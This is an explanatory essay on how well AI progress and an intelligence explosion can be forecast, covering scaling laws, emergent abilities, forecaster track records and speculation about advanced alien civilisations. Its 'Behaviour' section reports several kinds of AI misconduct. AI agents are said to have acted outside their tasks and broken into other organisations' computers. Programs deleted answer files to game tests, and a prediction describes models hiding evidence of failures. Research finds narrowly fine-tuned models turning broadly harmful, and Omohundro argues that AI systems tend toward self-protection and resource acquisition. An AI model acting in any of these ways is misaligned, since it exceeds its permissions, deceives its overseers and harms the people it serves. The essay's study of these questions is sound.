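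Telling the two situations apart requires separating the gains that come from automation from those that come from more staff and chips. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish how they divide their research spending between people, experiments and running AI systems that do research. Chan and colleagues suggest that policymakers consider making companies report such figures to governments and outside auditors. If progress kept accelerating at a company whose staff and computing power stayed the same, that would be much stronger evidence of a self-sustaining loop than any figure for the share of code that AI writes.

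## How well the recent development of AI was foreseen

Nobody can yet check forecasts of an intelligence explosion, but some forecasts of ordinary AI progress can now be compared with what happened. A forecaster in 2020 could have been right or wrong about four things: how well AI systems would perform overall, which abilities they would have, when those abilities would arrive, and how the systems would behave.

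### Overall performance

Developers train a language model to predict the next token in a large body of text. Its loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that always gives the right token a 25 per cent chance has a loss of 1.39, and one that always gives it 50 per cent has a loss of 0.69.

A scaling law relates this loss to the size of the model, the amount of training text or the computing power used. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that the loss was proportional to *C*^−0.054, where *C* is computing power used efficiently. Ten times the computing power therefore cuts the loss by about 12 per cent, and halving it takes about 380,000 times as much. Later versions add a floor, because even a perfect model can't know exactly what somebody will write next:

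*L* = *F* + *A*/*C*^α

Here *L* is the loss, *F* is the floor, and *A* and α are constants. A forecaster trains several small models, estimates *F*, *A* and α from their losses, and calculates the loss of a much larger model before anyone builds it.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a forecast of this type. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI predicted the model's final loss by fitting the formula to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its computing power. OpenAI used no partial results from GPT-4 and reported that the prediction closely matched the final loss. FriendliAI's *About Delphi* describes a stricter test on a series of open models, because the developers registered their forecast in advance. Using a 300th of the largest model's computing power, they predicted its loss to within 0.2 per cent.

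The forecasts become less certain the further they reach, because a small error in the exponent matters more with distance from the small models, as *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) explains. With no floor and an estimated exponent wrong by 0.005, the predicted loss would be off by about 2 per cent for a model with 100 times the computing power and about 5 per cent for one with 10,000 times.

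A scaling law also describes only one way of building models. Kaplan and colleagues' results implied that a developer with ten times the computing power should make the model about five times larger. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that model size and training text should grow at the same rate, so the model should be only about three times larger and trained on more text. Developers who followed the earlier advice had used too little text, according to *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026). A forecaster could therefore have predicted the next model's loss accurately without knowing that there was a better way to build it.

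Lourie, Cho and colleagues also show that it is easy to miss a scaling law. They trained small models with many settings, such as how strongly each example changes the model. When they tried only 4 combinations of settings per scale, they saw no law. With 64 combinations they found a rough law, and with 256 they found an accurate one.

People have predicted this one measure of very advanced systems unusually well. But a scaling law doesn't predict how much computing power developers will use, or what a model with a loss of 1.39 can do.

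### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They argued that nobody can predict such abilities simply by extrapolating from smaller models. If this is right, an AI system could pass a threshold and gain an ability its developers did not foresee, even while its loss falls exactly as they expected.

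*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) replied that many of the jumps came from how researchers had scored the answers. Suppose a task has ten steps and an answer counts only if every step is right. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, and mistakes are independent, it completes the task with probability *p*¹⁰. The table shows six invented models, from smallest to largest.

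| Single steps right | Whole tasks right | Chance of scoring zero on a 100-task test |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 91% |
| 60% | 0.6% | 55% |
| 70% | 2.8% | 6% |
| 80% | 11% | Almost none |
| 90% | 35% | Almost none |
| 99% | 90% | Almost none |

Accuracy on single steps rises steadily, but the share of whole tasks completed stays close to zero for the first three models and then rises sharply. A researcher who tested the two smallest models on 100 tasks could easily conclude that they lacked the ability entirely, although counting correct steps would have shown improvement from one to the next.

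Schaeffer and colleagues found that models in the GPT-3 family seemed to acquire four-digit addition suddenly when only a perfect answer counted, but improved smoothly when the score depended on how many digits were wrong. With more test questions, even the smallest models did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92 per cent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two scoring rules, which give an answer either full marks or none.

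The jumps still matter, because someone adding up a bill needs every digit to be right, and a model that succeeds 90 per cent of the time is useful in ways that one with 3 per cent is not. But a sudden jump can be predictable. A forecaster who had measured the 50, 60 and 70 per cent in the table could have extrapolated from them to estimate when whole tasks would become feasible. The cause of the jump is visible beforehand to anyone who knows which steps to count, whereas in the two-scale model of invention it was almost invisible.

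OpenAI used a similar method to forecast GPT-4's results on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. It extrapolated the average logarithm of the success rate from models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing power. The forecasts were accurate for most groups of problems, although GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group. However, the method requires small models to solve each problem at least occasionally, and OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems. The test therefore did not cover abilities that small models lack completely, which matter most for the conjecture.

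Trends in ability can also reverse. In a task called Hindsight Neglect, a model has to judge whether a bet was sensible without being misled by how it turned out. Larger models had been doing worse on it, so anyone extrapolating from their scores would have expected GPT-4 to do even worse, but it did much better.

### Where the dispute over emergence stands

Zhengxiao Du and colleagues object in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) that a smooth score may not measure the ability at all. Suppose the answer to half the questions in a yes-or-no test is yes. A model that gives "yes" a 90 per cent chance every time has an average Brier score of 0.41, and a larger model that gives it 50 per cent every time scores 0.25. The larger model has the better (lower) score, even though neither model's answers depend on the question.

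Du and colleagues found that some abilities appear only when the training loss falls below a certain level. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes their finding that "continuous metrics cannot eliminate the observed tipping point". If so, a developer can use scaling laws to predict when the next model will reach a given loss, but may not know which loss matters for an ability until some model has passed it.

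In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tests from an earlier study to find out how common irregular progress is. Only 18 (39 per cent) showed smooth, predictable improvement as loss fell. On the others, results got worse, changed direction, jumped suddenly, showed no trend or were too noisy to judge. The pattern could also depend on how researchers ran the test. For example, results on a test of common sense rose and fell in one study but followed a clean trend in another that used a different number of answer choices, among other changes.

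The 39 per cent figure comes from one set of models and tests, so it is not a general limit on foresight. Lourie, Hu and Cho expect that better techniques might make more abilities predictable. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes one promising result, in which measures based on probabilities made five well-known tests over 80 per cent predictable with 0.01 per cent of the final computing power.

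The dispute was still unresolved in 2026. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) presents the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested, and Lourie, Cho and colleagues say that well-chosen metrics remove some of the irregularity but not all of it. The metric argument does show that a sudden jump in a score isn't proof that nobody could have foreseen it, but it doesn't establish that developers can foresee every ability. All these methods extrapolate from test results, so they can't reveal an ability that nobody has thought of testing.

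### Dates

To predict when an ability will arrive, a forecaster also has to predict how much computing power people will buy and how fast training methods will improve, and one wrong estimate can spoil the result. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated when developers could afford to train an AI system powerful enough to transform the world. According to a review quoted in the LessWrong discussion of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, she was close on spending and on the price of computing, but assumed that algorithms would improve by 30 per cent a year when the real figure was about 200 per cent. Over five years, those rates compound to a 3.7-fold and a 243-fold improvement respectively. Her figure came mainly from a study of a single image-recognition task, on which researchers had already made most of the easy improvements.

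Experts on a Forecasting Research Institute panel have also underestimated AI progress. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best score on the hard part of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, would be 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 per cent soon after the survey closed. The institute had previously found that experts and skilled general forecasters underestimated progress on three other tests, including one in mathematics.

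The coding result is less dramatic than it looks because, as a reader pointed out below the institute's post, the 33 per cent was 5 problems out of 15. The experts' forecast of 14 per cent was about 2 problems, so they were off by about 3. Four earlier models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. The problems also change over time, so later models may score lower on a new set.

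A survey by the AI Digest reached people who expected faster progress. Half of its 421 respondents thought that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results:

| Measure | At the start | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
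| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 41% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.6% |

A crude rule would have predicted these test scores nearly as well as the forecasters did. The rule, made up after the results were known, is that each percentage score ends halfway between its starting value and 100. It would have been closer than the forecasters on three of the four tests scored in percentages, but far too high on FrontierMath. Its average error would have been 13 percentage points, compared with 10 for the forecasters.

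The result for SWE-bench Verified may partly reflect a fault in the test. In February 2026 OpenAI said that at least 59 per cent of the 138 problems it audited, or about 16 per cent of the whole set, had faulty checks that reject correct solutions. Forecasters who expected 88 per cent may have overestimated the test's reliability rather than the models' ability.

The respondents underestimated revenue by almost half, partly because they started from an outdated figure. The companies' combined revenue rate was already about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024. The outdated figure doesn't explain the whole error, because many people expected revenue to double or triple, and even tripling $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion. The respondents also gave chances of 60, 65 and 30 per cent to three increases in OpenAI's own ratings of how dangerous its models were. All three increases happened, so the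 respondents' average Brier score was 0.26, slightly worse than if they had answered 50 per cent every time.

The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, erred mostly in the other direction. It describes AI taking over programming and then advancing to superintelligence during 2027. Eli Lifland, one of its writers, said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that this timeline was close to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast when they started writing. A scenario this detailed is unlikely to be right in every particular, so it makes more sense to compare its pace with that of actual events.

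*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), by the AI Futures Project, which also wrote the AI 2027 scenario, estimates that the measurable quantities had moved at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. At that pace, a development the scenario expects in a year would take about 18 months. Weighting each prediction equally gives an average of 75 per cent, but 7 of the 15 predictions were about computing power, so the group prefers to average by category.

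The average combines very different results. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly ahead of the predicted $18 billion, and a member of the grading team later commented on Second Thoughts that it had moved further ahead. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would reach 85 per cent by mid-2025, but the actual score was 74.5 per cent. Progress on METR's time horizons was 1.04 times as fast as forecast when compared with a central trajectory from the forecasters' 2025 model, and 0.66 times as fast when compared with a graph they had published that contained an error. The lower figure is the fairer score for what readers were told at the time.

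The group's own forecasts moved later during 2025. Some other forecasters were bolder and more clearly wrong. Elon Musk said that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025, which *2025 in AI predictions* judges mostly false. The same collection includes Aidan McLau's forecast of a 60 per cent chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, that year. No o-series model did. But in September 2026 OpenAI made a claim about one of these problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations, using a different model. If the claim holds up, the forecast's date was wrong by less than a year.

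Forecasters have therefore both underestimated and overestimated progress, and their predictions seem to depend a great deal on who is asked. The expert panel predicted too little progress on tests, while *AI 2027* predicted too much.

### Behaviour

Predicting an AI system's abilities is different from predicting its behaviour. One of the clearest surprises about behaviour came from fine-tuning, in which developers train a finished model further on a small set of examples. One could reasonably expect a model fine-tuned on insecure computer code to write insecure code and otherwise stay the same.

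In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained several models to write insecure code. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the models did so, but also gave toxic and harmful answers to general questions unrelated to programming. The effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and a Qwen model.

Betley and colleagues also trained models on secure code, and on insecure code presented as educational. Neither produced the effect, and the second result shows that insecure code alone was not enough to cause it. A plausible explanation is that the model learned something more general from the original examples, such as to act like an assistant that harms its users.

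Other researchers have since found similar effects in other subjects. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) examined three models, one narrowly trained in medicine, one in finance and one in sports. Researchers gave each model 168 prompts from outside its subject and collected eight answers to each prompt. They classed 26.8 per cent of the medical model's answers as misaligned, 34.5 per cent of the finance model's and 27.3 per cent of the sports model's. Most answers were acceptable, so a short test could give a misleading impression of any of these models.

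The direction of this change was surprising, since narrow training affected behavior in areas that the examples did not cover. Whether anyone could have foreseen it is less clear. Developers already knew that training can have side effects, but they could not have predicted from that alone that training on bad code leads to toxic answers about other subjects. After the first result, the outcome in medicine or finance was much easier to guess. The phenomenon fits the learnability condition in Hughes and colleagues' definition of open-endedness, because people who had seen one case could better predict later ones.

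In 2026 several companies reported that AI agents had acted outside their assigned tasks, and some had broken into other organisations' computers. Earlier writers had predicted such events in broad terms. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that advanced systems would tend to acquire resources and protect themselves across a wide range of goals, unless their designers prevented it. The evolved programs that deleted answer files had also shown that a system may pursue a high score by interfering with the test.

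*AI 2027* was more specific. It predicted that training an AI to write code and browse the web would also make it a good hacker, and that a model would sometimes hide evidence of its failures to get better ratings. Its prediction that 2025 would bring no incidents in ordinary use as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024 was less accurate. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Musk's company xAI, called itself "MechaHitler". The AI Futures Project is unsure whether this made the prediction wrong, because users had prompted some of the behaviour.

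None of these writers could have told a company which agent would misbehave, when, or how. But a broad warning can still be useful. A company that expects agents to look for ways around a test can restrict their internet access without knowing exactly what they will try.

### Errors that the surveys could not find

Most of the errors in the surveys were about how fast AI would develop. Coding scores rose sooner and revenue grew faster than experts expected, and Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress was too low. But this is partly because the surveys, like the hit rates of older forecasts, leave out developments nobody asked about. For example, none of the surveys asked whether narrow training could cause broadly harmful behaviour, so failing to foresee it would not have counted as an error.

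An open-ended story is a better test of direction, because the writer has to decide what belongs in it. Kokotajlo published "What 2026 Looks Like" in 2021. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* describes it as remarkably accurate but lists three mistakes. Two of them were correct predictions with the wrong dates. The story has the United States restricting chip exports to China in 2024 and AI beating people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in 2022.

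Kokotajlo's third mistake was to expect a rise in AI-generated propaganda, which did not happen. AI systems did learn to write persuasive text, so he was wrong about what people would do with the ability or how much difference it would make, as Dixon was about cheap phone lines. The 2021 story is also a favourable case, since people went back to it because it had turned out well, and its reviewer was a co-author of *AI 2027*.

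## What can be said of civilisations far ahead of ours

Some versions of the conjecture cover every technical civilisation, including any that are millions of years older than ours. Nobody has observed such an older civilisation, so we have no records of their growth and cannot check forecasts about them. Claims about them are based on extrapolation from our own history, on physics, or on arguments about which civilisations would spread.

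### Extrapolating from a single case

Steven Dick (2003), in *Bringing Culture to Cosmos*, argued that most intelligence in the universe is probably machine intelligence. Dick, an American historian of astronomy, had three premises:

1. Other civilisations could be billions of years old. If intelligence takes about five billion years to evolve, as on Earth, it could have appeared in our galaxy four or five billion years ago.
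2. A technological civilisation lasts more than 100 years, and probably much longer.
3. In the long run, cultural evolution overtakes biological evolution and produces something beyond biological intelligence.

The third premise depends on what Dick calls the Intelligence Principle. Under this principle, the main force behind cultural evolution is the drive to maintain, improve and pass on knowledge and intelligence, and "to the extent intelligence can be improved, it will be improved". He reasoned that a society that refused to improve its intelligence would fall behind others that did. He thought a civilisation that survived for 1,000 years after inventing computers would almost certainly have become a machine civilisation.

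The principle is less convincing where there are no competitors. A government that ruled a whole planet could ban machine intelligence without falling behind a rival. Dick replied to such objections that moral and legal restraints may weaken over long periods. This is plausible, because one successful violation in any year would be enough to defeat the ban.

Dick also calculated that only one civilisation in a million is still biological, because the biological stage lasts about a thousand years out of a billion. This assumes that civilisations typically survive for a billion years. If they lasted 5,000 years, one in five would be biological.

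He claimed to foresee little more than this. He wrote that without a theory of cultural evolution, we can't predict even our own near future, let alone the nature of civilisations millions of years older. His argument therefore supports a threshold and one broad direction, but gives little basis for predicting what the machines would do.

In *The transcension hypothesis*, the futurist John Smart (2012) made a bolder prediction, that advanced civilisations develop towards a common end. In his account, they use ever smaller, denser and more efficient technology, turn away from outer space, and finally live in something like a black hole, which he thinks may be an ideal place to compute. He sees this as an example of development, which is predictable, rather than evolution, which mostly isn't. Identical twins, for example, have different fingerprints, but both grow two lungs and a liver. If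 Smart is right, the most advanced civilisations are the easiest to predict, at least in their final direction.

It is hard to know which changes are developmental. Biologists know that lungs are developmental and fingerprints aren't because they have compared many twins, but we have only one technical civilisation to study. Convergence in biology shows that separate lineages can reach similar solutions, but not that all civilisations end up in black holes. Computer parts have also been shrinking for only several decades, a very short trend from which to extrapolate that far.

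As tests of his idea, Smart predicts that every civilisation's stray radio signals should stop as it turns inward, and that astronomers should eventually find fewer planets with signs of life in the older, inner part of the galaxy's habitable region. A very old civilisation that still leaked radio signals would count against his idea, because he allows no exceptions. But silence would not show that he was right. Earth's own radio leakage has declined since the mid-twentieth century simply because communication became more efficient.

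### Whether intelligence and technology last

Dick and Smart both assume that intelligence keeps growing. In *Permanence*, the Serbian astronomer Milan Ćirković examined the opposite possibility, which he took from Karl Schroeder's novel of the same name. In the novel, intelligence is an adaptation like any other, and natural selection preserves it only while it is useful. A species stops thinking about whatever it has mastered, just as people can throw a stone without thinking about how. A species that could maintain its machines by instinct might not need to think at all.

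Its descendants could then lose the machines too. One character gives the example of people who move into a swamp and keep it drained with pumps. Eventually a war or a breakdown stops the pumps, and the crocodiles return, because they need only swim and eat to survive. On this view, a species that develops faster also declines sooner, so rapid progress is not evidence that progress will last.

Ćirković did not endorse the idea, and noted that a civilisation could build layers of safeguards against such a decline. If a civilisation has ten independent safeguards, each with a 10 per cent chance of failing in any century, and repairs them all before the next, the chance that all ten fail in the same century is one in ten billion, or about one in 10,000 over a hundred million years. The safeguards may not be independent, however, since one war could destroy all ten. *Fermi's Paradox* (2009),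 also by Ćirković, adds that future evolution may not work by natural selection, and that the engineering works of extinct civilisations might still be visible. The hypothesis is therefore speculative, but it shows that the Intelligence Principle is not a law.

In *Is Technological Civilization the Universal Culmination of Intellectual Evolution?*, Olev Vinn (2026) doubts that intellectual evolution culminates in technology. He regards technology as compensation for weakness. People write, for example, because they forget, and build telescopes because their eyesight is poor. A being with unlimited memory, reasoning, senses and lifespan would need no technology. Vinn suggests that successful civilisations create beings close to this ideal and then abandon their technology, or that such beings evolve without ever having any.

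But memory and reasoning require matter and energy, so no physical being could have unlimited memory or reasoning ability. A being that needed more than its body could supply would again have a use for tools, and one made by engineers would itself be technology. Vinn's argument is more useful as a warning against assuming that greater intelligence always means larger or more visible machines.

### Limits that apply to everyone

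Some predictions hold whatever a civilisation wants, provided that present physics is right. Nothing can travel faster than light, and nobody can use more energy than they can collect. Erasing information also has a minimum cost, which the physicist Rolf Landauer worked out in 1961. Erasing one bit at temperature *T* releases at least this much heat:

*E* = *k*·*T*·ln 2

Here *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. *Bridging the Band Gap* (2021) reports that experimenters confirmed the limit in 2012. *Rebuilding the Habitable Zone from the Bottom Up with Computational Zones* (2023) reports that ordinary computers use millions of times more energy than this limit, so they could still become much more efficient.

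At 300 K, about the temperature of a warm room, the minimum is 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The Sun gives out 3.83 × 10²⁶ joules a second. A civilisation that captured all of it could therefore erase at most

3.83 × 10²⁶ / 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ ≈ 1.3 × 10⁴⁷ bits a second.

With the same energy, a computer at 30 K would erase ten times as many bits as one at 300 K, but it would also have to get rid of its heat at 30 K. Each square metre of a surface radiates heat in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature, so a sphere that radiates the Sun's whole output needs a radius of about 1.7 times the Earth's distance from the Sun at 300 K, and about 170 times that distance at 30 K.

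The figure applies only to erasing information, so a reversible computation, which never discards any, avoids it in principle. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, conclude that even the most advanced civilisations would have to do some computing that gives off heat. Joan Vaccaro and Stephen Barnett argued in 2011, in work cited by *A technological capability scale for civilizations from the Kardashev and Barrow scales* (2026), that erasure need not use energy, because it could use another conserved quantity, such as angular momentum, instead.

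People who accept the same limit can also disagree about what a civilisation would do. Sandberg and his co-authors suggested that old civilisations might be dormant until the universe is colder, when each joule will erase more bits. Charles Bennett, Hanson and Jess Riedel objected in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* (2019) that a civilisation need not wait, because it can already transfer its waste entropy to things other than the cold sky.

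The limits do show that growth in resources can't keep accelerating. The world now uses about 20 trillion watts. If that grew by 3 per cent a year, it would equal the Sun's output in about 1,000 years. Further growth would require other stars, and the speed of light limits how quickly anyone can reach them. *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (2024) notes that colonisation can't stay exponential, since every colony takes up space.

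A civilisation that expands in all directions at a constant speed fills a volume proportional to the cube of the time since it started. Doubling that volume takes 26 per cent of the time it has already spent expanding. After 1,000 years the next doubling takes 260 years, and after a million years it takes 260,000. The doubling time therefore grows, whereas the conjecture predicts that it shrinks. This calculation gives only a coarse prediction and doesn't cover what the civilisation would do with its stars.

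### Which civilisations would spread

Selection offers another way to predict behaviour without knowing anyone's motives. Suppose that 99 civilisations each stay at one star and one spreads to 10,000. About 99 per cent of inhabited star systems then belong to the one that spread, so a random inhabited system would probably contain colonists, even though the civilisation that sent them was an exception.

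*Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) uses this reasoning to predict how colonists at the frontier would behave. Each colony grows for a while and then launches small craft, called seeds, towards other stars. If colonists could keep up with the frontier while increasing their numbers, some could multiply more slowly in exchange for speed, pull ahead and become the new frontier. This continues until nobody can go faster without dying out, so on average only one seed from each colony succeeds. If a colony launches 1,000 seeds, about 999 fail.

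Hanson's result holds only if colonists have varied values, colonies make their own decisions, and empty star systems cannot be reserved. He added in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008) that the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate. A civilisation that could enforce common rules might prevent the race. *Space races* objects that if ships travel very long distances between stops, there are few generations of colonists, so selection has less opportunity to change them.

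Ćirković and Bradbury, in *Galactic Gradients, Postbiological Evolution and the Apparent Failure of SETI*, argue that machine civilisations may lose the urge to expand because that urge comes from biology. Hanson can answer that the urge doesn't matter if even a few of them expand for some other reason. But selection could also favour restraint. Carl Sagan and William Newman argued in 1983 that aggressive civilisations destroy themselves once their weapons are powerful enough, so only peaceful ones live long enough to colonise much of the galaxy. They acknowledged that this restraint would have to extend to almost every individual. Exceptions are therefore a much bigger problem for their argument than for Hanson's.

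It still assumes that those few expanders exist. If one civilisation in a million becomes an expander and only a thousand civilisations ever arise within reach, the chance that any of them is an expander is about 0.1 per cent.

*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) offers indirect evidence that expanders exist. If life has to pass through several very unlikely steps to reach our level, its chance of having done so rises steeply with the time available. With six such steps, doubling the time multiplies the chance by 64. Many stars will last much longer than the Sun, so most advanced life should appear far in the future, and humans seem surprisingly early. Expanders would explain this, because they would soon occupy the universe and prevent later civilisations from arising.

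The evidence is weaker if planets around small, long-lived stars can't support advanced life. With six steps and no planet habitable for more than ten billion years, humans would still be in roughly the earliest tenth, but that could easily be chance.

### What the silent sky shows

Earth-like planets in our galaxy are on average almost two billion years older than Earth, according to a study that Ćirković cites. Fermi's paradox is the puzzle of why we nevertheless see no sign of older civilisations. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) reports that searches have found no strong evidence of civilisations using energy on the scale of a galaxy. This suggests that such civilisations are rare or absent, but machines could still be spreading quietly.

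The silence is compatible with very different histories:

| What might be true | Silent sky? | What it would mean for the conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody else is within range | Yes | Nothing |
| Civilisations soon destroy themselves | Yes | Development stops early |
| Intelligence fades | Yes, unless old works remain visible | Development goes into reverse |
| Civilisations turn inward | Yes | Change is rapid, but its direction is predictable |
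| Advanced minds abandon technology | Yes | Technology is only a stage |
| Civilisations expand at almost the speed of light | Usually | Expansion is fast, but its volume doubles ever more slowly |
| Many civilisations expand slowly and visibly | No | Their direction is partly predictable |

Fast expansion leaves the sky silent because light from a civilisation arrives only slightly before its colonists. If a civilisation a million light years away started expanding towards us at 90 per cent of the speed of light, we could see it for about 110,000 years before it arrived. At half the speed of light, we could see it for a million years. Once colonists have taken a planet, its earlier inhabitants are unlikely to still be there to observe them.

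Hanson and colleagues inferred from the silence that expanders must travel at over half the speed of light, so the silence can't also serve as independent support for their model. They also assume that expanders visibly change the regions they control. In Hanson's earlier version of the selection argument, from 1998, colonised regions could instead look almost empty to astronomers, because colonists left behind would hurry to catch up with the frontier.

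Evidence favours a hypothesis only to the extent that it is more likely if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. For example, if a silent sky has a 90 per cent chance when the conjecture is true and a 95 per cent chance when it is false, someone who began at 50 per cent confidence should drop to about 49. These probabilities are invented, but there is little reason in the table to think the real ones are far apart, because silence is expected in most of its rows, including some with rapid development and some with none.

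Our failure to detect other civilisations is better evidence against narrower claims, such as that civilisations are common and most of them soon rebuild their galaxies in ways we could see. It is much weaker evidence about quiet civilisations, because searches for their signals have covered only a tiny fraction of the galaxy's stars.
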